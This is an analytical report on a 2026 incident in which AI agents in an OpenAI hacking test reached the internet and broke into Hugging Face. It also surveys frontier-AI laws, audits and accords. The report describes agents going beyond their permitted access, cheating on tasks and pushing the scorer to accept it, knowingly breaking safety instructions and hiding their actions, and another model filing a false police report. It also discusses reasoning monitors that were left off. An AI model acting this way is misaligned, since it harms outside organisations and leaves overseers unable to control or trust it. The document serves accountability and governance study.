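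In hindsight, it is easy to be too hard on the staff who saw the first signs. An engineer who stopped a test after every odd alert would stop many harmless ones. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to excuse, because responders knew by then that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own systems. They fixed the weaknesses they found and restarted the tests within two days, and agents were back on the internet a day later. NASA's engineers had treated O-ring damage in much the same way, though NASA's standards slipped over years and OpenAI's staff had only weeks.

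### Why nobody was watching

OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test because a model that refuses to hack would look less capable than it is, and the company might then release it with too little protection.

But this reason doesn't explain every missing safeguard. OpenAI already used software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Such monitoring need not make a model worse at hacking, so OpenAI could have run it during the test without distorting the result. The company had used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests.

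OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible but not very strong evidence, because the company made the estimate itself in August, after improving its monitors for the investigation using what it had learned about the attack. The monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

The design of the test also made trouble more likely. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, 93% were among these 198. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour in training, when agents got high scores by cheating. OpenAI did not intend any of this, but people there had chosen the tasks, the rewards and the level of supervision.

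### Who stopped work, and when

OpenAI began stopping the hacking test on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models that had done most of the damage, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. It announced on 28 July that it had deactivated the main model. The next day it shut down another version it had missed from the same family.

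A wider pause followed, in which OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while the company ran smaller ones to check its safeguards. Axios reported that the company had also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI said the work had caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

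OpenAI made these decisions itself, and its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They also propose a test for the authority to stop work: someone must have used it or tried it out under independent observation. OpenAI has now used its own. The pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without a court order. But OpenAI paused only after the attack, while the world's press and several state governments were watching, and the chances to prevent the harm had come earlier, on 27 June and 7 July.

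OpenAI has since changed its procedures. It promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that its staff had been unsure about all three. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which NASA failed to do before the Challenger launch. OpenAI also decides which alerts count as most severe, and the rule's value depends on that decision.

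### What outsiders checked

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The visit helped correct OpenAI's July explanation, which was that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its August post and added that the effort was pointless, because its version of the test did not check for this kind of cheating. The correction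 took five weeks, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency took six years to correct its first explanation of Chernobyl.

But the researchers' review was limited. It covered 26 June to 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, and Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. The sightings in late May were outside both periods. The researchers were studying the agents' conduct, while the hardest questions about accountability concern the staff. OpenAI could remove information before publication, although the researchers stated that nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

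METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. An official accident investigator such as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board can demand evidence and witnesses, whereas METR depended on OpenAI's invitation.

Through its lawyers, OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. This arrangement is common in the United States and can help a company keep an expert's work confidential if somebody sues. CrowdStrike's involvement gives some reassurance that the technical account is right, but outsiders can't rely on seeing what it found.

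The evidence for the main claims is uneven:

| Claim | Main source |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's own investigation, and OpenAI's |
| What the agents did from 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI's records, which METR and Redwood researchers examined |
| What staff saw in May, and why tests continued in June and July | OpenAI's account of its own conduct |
| Better monitoring would have caught the attack | OpenAI's own tests after the event |

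Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI, so its evidence is especially useful. Adrien Carreira, one of its investigators, wrote in its technical review that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). This supports OpenAI's claim that the agents were pursuing the test and were not trying to damage Hugging Face.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding of failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

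The panel has faced questions about its own independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, another frontier developer. Those links deserve disclosure, but the panel's conclusions were not favourable to either company.

### Incidents found by looking back

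After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and broken into the systems of real organisations.

Three incidents in 141,000 records is a rate of about one in 47,000. A person reviewing a sample of a few hundred would almost certainly have missed them all, but developers run so many tests that even a very low rate can produce several victims. Anthropic found these cases only because it searched old records after a rival's public failure.

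Meta also said in the weeks after the attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Google has acknowledged similar incidents, according to Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper that cites the BBC. The companies should not be ranked by how many incidents they have disclosed, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than a developer that hardly looks. Recorded injuries at a workplace can rise for the same reason after an inspector makes it keep fuller logs.

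Other cases reached public bodies:

- In July one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, which the company disclosed months later. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website.
- OpenAI told UN Trade and Development, a United Nations agency, about activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times. The agency then called for mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026).
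- California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government systems that held medical information (Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*).

In each of these cases the developer held most of the evidence, and the affected organisation might have seen only strange traffic, so it matters a great deal how quickly the developer tells the victim. 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки* reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a policy of disclosing incidents even while their importance was uncertain. A federal task force has since ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Ars Technica, cited by Infobae, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both been slow to give notice in some cases.

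### Developer, contractor and host

Several organisations besides OpenAI had weaknesses that the agents used. The agents reached the internet from an internal service made by JFrog, a software supplier. Hugging Face had flaws in its systems, and some of its users had left their credentials exposed online. Agents also passed through an account at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had left the account open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's platform was "not compromised in anyway" (Willison (2026)).

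OpenAI still seems to bear most of the responsibility. JFrog could not fix a flaw that it didn't know about, and neither Modal nor Hugging Face had agreed to take part in the test. Only OpenAI knew that it was running powerful agents with reduced safeguards, and it could have stopped them at any time. In its August post, OpenAI did not try to shift the blame to its suppliers and wrote that the incident "should never have occurred".

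Anthropic's cases are less clear because another company ran the test environment. A contractor that promises an environment without internet access should make sure it has none. But the developer chooses the contractor, supplies the model and can read the records afterwards. If only the contractor were responsible, the developer would have less reason to check. Laufer and colleagues describe a similar effect in their model of a safety rule that covers only one of two firms.

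People also disagree about how much to attribute to the agents themselves. OpenAI wrote that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that this kind of language relieves the company of some of the pressure, because "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards" (The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026)). Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the same newspaper that, as far as anyone could tell, the system had carried out the hack by itself.

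Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some agents wrote in their reasoning that doing so was probably outside their task. But people did decide to run the test, remove the safeguards and carry on after the warnings. Those are the decisions an overseer can question and punish. A chemical company is likewise responsible for a runaway reaction in its tank, even if no employee wanted it.

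### Investigations and lawsuits

State prosecutors were the first to act. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the attack, and others asked the company to preserve its documents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, made its own investigation public on 30 September. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, pointed out that technology leaders had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the day before. According to Infobae, the investigation covers the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, though METR may only hold evidence that the agency wants.

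In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for information about safety incidents, protective measures, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A spokesman said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By early November the agency had announced no formal action against either company.

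The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that companies must answer for harm caused by their chatbots. He said the logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. His account is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI records in which agents questioned whether the attack was within their task, but if he is right, the company would have less of an excuse.

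Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on the same day that the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. In its application, it warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. An investigation can therefore affect a company even without a penalty, by making it look riskier to investors.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's law against unfair business practices. He accuses the company of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper supervision and of misleading the public about it. He blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and he wants money and a court order to stop the practices. Ajker Patrika reports that this is thought to be the first case of its kind by an American state.

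OpenAI replied that it had cooperated with Bonta's office and that he was singling it out for a problem that every large AI laboratory has acknowledged. The complaint is partly fair, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all admitted similar incidents. But their failures don't explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June or resumed testing on 7 July.

The "knowingly" requirement will probably be hard to prove, because Bonta may have to show what particular people at OpenAI understood before the attack. So far, the public has mostly the company's own summary of this. A lawsuit could make more evidence public, as litigation did with DuPont's files on PFOA.

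A few days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits had separately sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. They asked the court to suspend further development of AI, arguing that the companies could not adequately control their systems. This is a far larger demand than Bonta's. A judge would need to be confident about future danger to grant it, whereas California can rely on an attack that has already happened.

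Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced on 18 November a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over apparent break-ins at banks by AI agents that nobody was controlling (Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành xâm nhập*). She did not name the banks or the other companies, and the investigation may not lead to charges. If it does, prosecutors will have to link a harmful act to one person's guilty decision, which they failed to do after Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX crashes. This may be even harder here, because no person carried out the act itself.

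## Laws and pledges on frontier AI: whom they bind and what they can compel

The officials pursuing OpenAI are relying mostly on general laws about business practices and crime. Legislators have also written laws specifically for frontier AI. They had to decide whether these laws would apply to a company because of the model it trains, how somebody uses that model, or the company's size and activities.

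### The model, its use or the company

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated individual AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's main test was whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations by a computer). Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, see practical advantages in such a threshold, because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and an official can verify it. But computation is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

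The drafts of SB 1047 show how the coverage of such a definition can change over time. In May 2024 the bill covered models above the threshold and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. That version would have covered more models as training became more efficient. The final version mainly covered models that were above the threshold and had cost more than $100 million to train. As computing became cheaper, some models above the threshold would no longer have been covered.

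Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, prefer entity-based regulation, which depends on features of the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they point to OpenAI's o1 models of late 2024, which improved by doing more computation on each question after training. The small version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold.

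Even counting the operations is hard, because developers use one model to write training material for the next, restart runs that fail, and increasingly use models to design other models. Lawmakers would have to specify which of this computation counts, and two states might count the same model differently.

Legislators could instead name the dangerous behaviour itself, such as a model deceiving its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give companies a reason not to look for that behaviour. Their worry seems realistic, because DuPont's executives put off a study of PFOA until somebody sued.

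Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A spy could steal a training method, or a company could quietly abolish the committee meant to review its risks.

Regulating by use can reach many more people, even though it sounds lighter. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses that used AI in important decisions about consumers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a firm that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. That firm could do nothing about an AI model that had learned during training to deceive people. Laufer and colleagues model regulation and find that a weak rule covering only the downstream firm can make the product less safe.

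Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank changes how it operates, so regulators supervise the bank itself. AI developers likewise keep changing their models and the systems around them after release. A drug, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it once.

### Who would escape a spending trigger

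Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into advanced general-purpose AI last year, or plans to this year. A covered company could then report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangers in all its models, so nobody would have to decide when a slightly altered model counts as new.

A company might try to escape coverage by splitting itself up. If a developer that spends $1.5 billion moved half its research to a sister company, each would spend $750 million and neither would be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that labour and banking law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that a split would be obvious. This seems right, and California's current law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates along with its own.

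Small developers are a harder problem. If cheap models could help people make biological weapons, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss much of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

Spending is also a proxy, and some of their objections to counting operations apply to it too. A developer that learned from its rivals' methods could build a comparable model for much less than $1 billion. But a spending trigger doesn't depend on which technique is producing the progress, so legislators would probably need to revise it less often.

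### What the statutes can compel

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by the American advocacy group ARI, lists three states with laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, the documents that explain how a company tests for dangers and responds to them. California has SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York has the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has SB 315. In California and New York, the main duties fall on companies that have trained a very large model and also earn more than $500 million a year.

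| Instrument | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Who audits, and who picks and pays the auditor | Who can stop a release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and critical incidents, usually within 15 days | No compulsory audit | Nobody under this law | Up to $1 million per violation |
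| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Auditors' qualifications and procedures | Registered auditors, if a developer chooses to hire one | Nobody under these laws | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, on similar tests | A safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit | Nobody under this law | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
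| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with the strictest duties generally above 10^25 operations | Technical documents and serious incidents, to the authorities | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | The largest developers | Reports on their models, and safety incidents | An independent organisation | No power in force | None in force |
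| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Nothing to the public | An external auditor that the company hires | Nobody outside the company | None |

Under SB 53, a company largely writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine the company for violating it. This is stronger than a voluntary promise, but ARI objects that the state laws don't guarantee that a framework is adequate, and if a company commits to little in its framework, the state has few commitments to enforce.

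The American fines are also small. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $600 million. Offshore fines were similarly trivial for BP before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

Of the instruments in the table, only the EU AI Act gives an official a clear power to stop a release. The Commission can demand information, test a model and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company that refuses. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

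The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in these laws, because the agents came from an internal test. The EU AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But losing control of a model is a critical incident under SB 53 only if somebody is killed or injured, so the attack might not have qualified on that ground.

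The FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory nationally. Its sponsors in the House of Representatives are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would judge whether a company's safety protocols kept the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. In September 2026, while the bill was still before Congress, OpenAI supported the audits but did not endorse the rest of the bill. The effect of the audits would depend heavily on who defined "acceptable". Auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit to check against, but there is no agreed limit for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

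### California's rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and Mondaq describes them as the first American state laws on who may audit AI. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register. An auditor can't take a job if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair its objectivity, and it can't review its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

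SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that show the state they have expertise in AI risks. These organisations must report each year on their methods and on any funding relevant to their independence.

No developer has to hire either kind of auditor. The main incentive to hire one is that, if somebody sues the developer over harm from its model, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could encourage developers to get audited, but also to look for a lenient auditor whose report they can show a judge. The rules on conflicts of interest reduce that risk but don't remove it, because a developer can still choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform there.

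Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the registration of auditors. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, including verification organisations placed inside frontier developers' offices, a "kill switch" that the government would verify, and a requirement that companies report more cases in which they lose control of a model.

### The White House accord

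President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The one-page accord describes four layers of control, according to National Law Review:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and after release. The accord mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
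2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

This structure would help warnings reach the people at the top, which did not happen at OpenAI or NASA, because a board committee would receive reports directly. But the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious danger, and it doesn't give the auditor the authority to stop anything.

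The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge. It does suggest that legislators might later turn its steps into law.

CNA reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

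The order of these dates is a little odd, because the auditors should be in place a month before the minimum standards they might use. The companies are also developing standards together, so an auditor could check a company against rules that the company helped to write. Responsible Care had a similar problem in its early years, when chemical companies assessed themselves against their own industry's codes.

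Still, public dates make broken promises easier to notice, and a broken promise may have legal consequences even though the accord itself imposes none. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. A developer that falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit could therefore face either kind of action.

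### When officials held back a release

The accord gives the government no power over releases, but officials had already held back models that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, in a confidential letter, to deny all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

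The government worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also present in other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Two weeks later the department allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", Fortune reported. It then withdrew the controls on both models after a review with the company (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

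In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of partners that the government had approved (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it is hard to call its agreement entirely voluntary.

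The order to Anthropic relied on export law, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal basis as "novel and uncertain". One rule the department cited concerns military intelligence users from a limited group of countries, yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

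It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Someone who types a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In 2016 the department itself said that having potential access to a technology did not amount to receiving it. The government could reply that a rival can collect huge numbers of answers and use them to train a copy. But the export rules already exempt the machine-readable form of software from controls on release to foreigners within the country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but because the department has withdrawn the controls, a court may never decide the question.

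People disagree about how far this practice extends. A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve or reject releases and that all cooperation is voluntary, according to the Greek news site Reporter. ARI claims that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. In September another official said it was policy to review every new frontier model before American companies shared it with foreign partners (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The evidence for a formal block is strong in Anthropic's case, but the claim that the practice is wider relies on unnamed officials and on ARI, which is campaigning for a different system.

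An executive order in June asked companies to submit advanced models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Developers therefore could not know in advance what would satisfy the government, and outsiders could not check whether it was treating competitors alike. Some people suspected the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February.

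ARI proposes a more limited emergency power. Named senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. This seems much better than a secret letter, because the government could still act quickly but would have to explain itself to a judge within days. That evidence might be hard to produce for a danger that has never occurred, although ARI would also require companies to include conditions for stopping in their own safety frameworks.

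### What companies have promised

Before there were laws on frontier AI, companies' own policies were the main written limits on it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

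Anthropic has a serious argument for this change, which is that a careful developer that stops while others continue may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. The new policy also commits the company to publishing reports on its models' risks. But a promise to pause would be most useful when developers are competing, and the condition releases Anthropic from that promise in a close race, which is the most likely situation. Anthropic also made the change by itself, as it could with any obligation it imposes on itself.

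In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow frontier development. He committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same. OpenAI has since said it still intends to do so.

Evaluators working inside an AI developer could notice things that an annual audit would miss, such as staff ignoring alerts. The closest model is probably banking, where the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams to supervise the largest banks. ARI wants the government to examine AI developers in the same way. However, a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when they become inconvenient, while a developer that has voluntarily let evaluators in can end their access, restrict what they see or let the contract run out.

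### Evaluators' money, access and freedom to publish

Auditors paid by the company they evaluate are the easiest kind to arrange, but also the hardest to trust. The accord doesn't specify who is qualified to evaluate a developer or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an evaluator could agree to examine only a narrow part of the safeguards, and that customers might mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from rules that favoured established auditors, but her point about scope is sound. METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, for example, did not cover the warning signs in May.

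METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that offends a developer could still lose the access it needs.

A government evaluator should be less dependent on the companies, but the American one is small and in some disarray. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since.

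The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. But more influence would do little for public accountability if nobody outside the government could read the findings.

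Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but no right to see American models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to certain American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. An evaluator that relies on goodwill can therefore lose access if a foreign government intervenes, even when the developer is willing to cooperate.

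There are good reasons not to publish everything: developers have legitimate trade secrets, and a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also works confidentially, but it is backed by a regulator that can shut reactors. The accord has no such backing, since auditors' reports go to the company's own board and nobody has to send them to the government.

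ARI suggests making private evaluators more independent in stages. At first, government examiners would do all the checking. Once there were enough competent private evaluators, each developer would choose one for each type of risk, and the government would also examine the developer. In the final stage, the government would assign a second private evaluator to check the same risk and would still do some examinations itself. Officials would have a reason to investigate the developer's chosen evaluator if it kept reporting fewer problems than the assigned one.

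## Comparative studies: which lessons carry over to AI developers

Embedded evaluators, compulsory incident reports and randomly assigned auditors have precedents in older industries. Researchers who recommend them for AI usually argue from a few well-known cases. The strength of their arguments depends on how they chose those cases and whether those cases could have proved them wrong.

### How researchers chose their cases

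Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied voluntary safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They draw four lessons from each industry and conclude that similar bodies could help with AI by using the developers' own expertise. But they picked two industries in which, by their own account, such bodies had been "key to improving safety outcomes". Two successes can show how a voluntary body improves safety, but not how often such bodies succeed. They might have drawn more cautious lessons if they had included Responsible Care, a voluntary programme whose members cut pollution no faster than other chemical companies.

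Barkett and colleagues chose to study Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented these disasters thoroughly. They identify four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that never reaches the people in charge, and overseers who grow too close to the company. They find signs of all four at AI companies. For example, each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one.

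All three organisations had failed, so the comparison could not show how many others had the same four problems and stayed safe. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these patterns in every industry it covered, but the review collected studies that already applied Vaughan's idea. They accept that "consistency is not proof", since resignations and revised safety policies could also mean that a company is learning.

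They do propose a test that could count against their view. If a company is learning, its safety policies should change when it discovers something new about the danger. If it is drifting, they should loosen when competitors catch up. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause when competitors are close, which fits drift. The same year, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its rules on pausing work, which fits learning. Two examples are too few to settle the question, but a researcher could classify every revision of every developer's policy this way.

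Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also start from famous disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They argue that people knew about the dangers beforehand and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons, though hindsight tends to make dangers look better known than they were. They also think worrying about hypothetical future AI distracts from the harm existing systems do, while Barkett and colleagues fear a failure too large to recover from. The two groups draw quite different priorities from much the same disasters, which suggests that the history only loosely constrains the conclusions.

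Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the product recall, and coded them against three questions:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

They found that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others, and concluded that one AI developer could start alone by publishing who holds each power. But their list includes only mechanisms that a general reader would recognise, so it leaves out most of the rules that one party tried alone and abandoned because its rivals ignored them, since people have mostly forgotten those.

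One of the paper's examples is the devil's advocate, a Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983 and then canonised more saints than any pope before him. The paper treats this as evidence of what happens when nobody can object. However, a pope who wanted more saints would probably have weakened the office and canonised more people anyway. The paper also includes failures, such as Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, and calls the old mechanisms "principles, not proof". It discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

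*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for auditing AI developers but does not test it. It defines four levels of assurance, according to how much auditors can see and how far they must take the company's word. The first level roughly matches the best current practice. The paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, with auditors seeing more private information and examining the whole company. Only at the fourth level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible, so no audit available today can rule it out. This admission is valuable because several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI.

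### Supervisors with discretion

Peter Wills argues for supervision in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* and in a shorter essay, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. A supervisor is an official who can demand information from a company and has wide discretion over what to require of it. Supervision applies to the whole company, so it fits the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour.

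Wills argues that only supervision can reduce the risks of frontier AI without losing too many of its benefits. A fixed rule for a fast-changing technology will soon be too strict in some places and too lax in others, whereas a supervisor can adjust. The experiments in Gujarat give this some support, because inspections found more of the worst polluters when officials chose the factories than when the factories were chosen at random.

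Discretion is also risky, and Wills would allow it only if other approaches cannot achieve the goal, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much freedom, and supervision has a real prospect of working.

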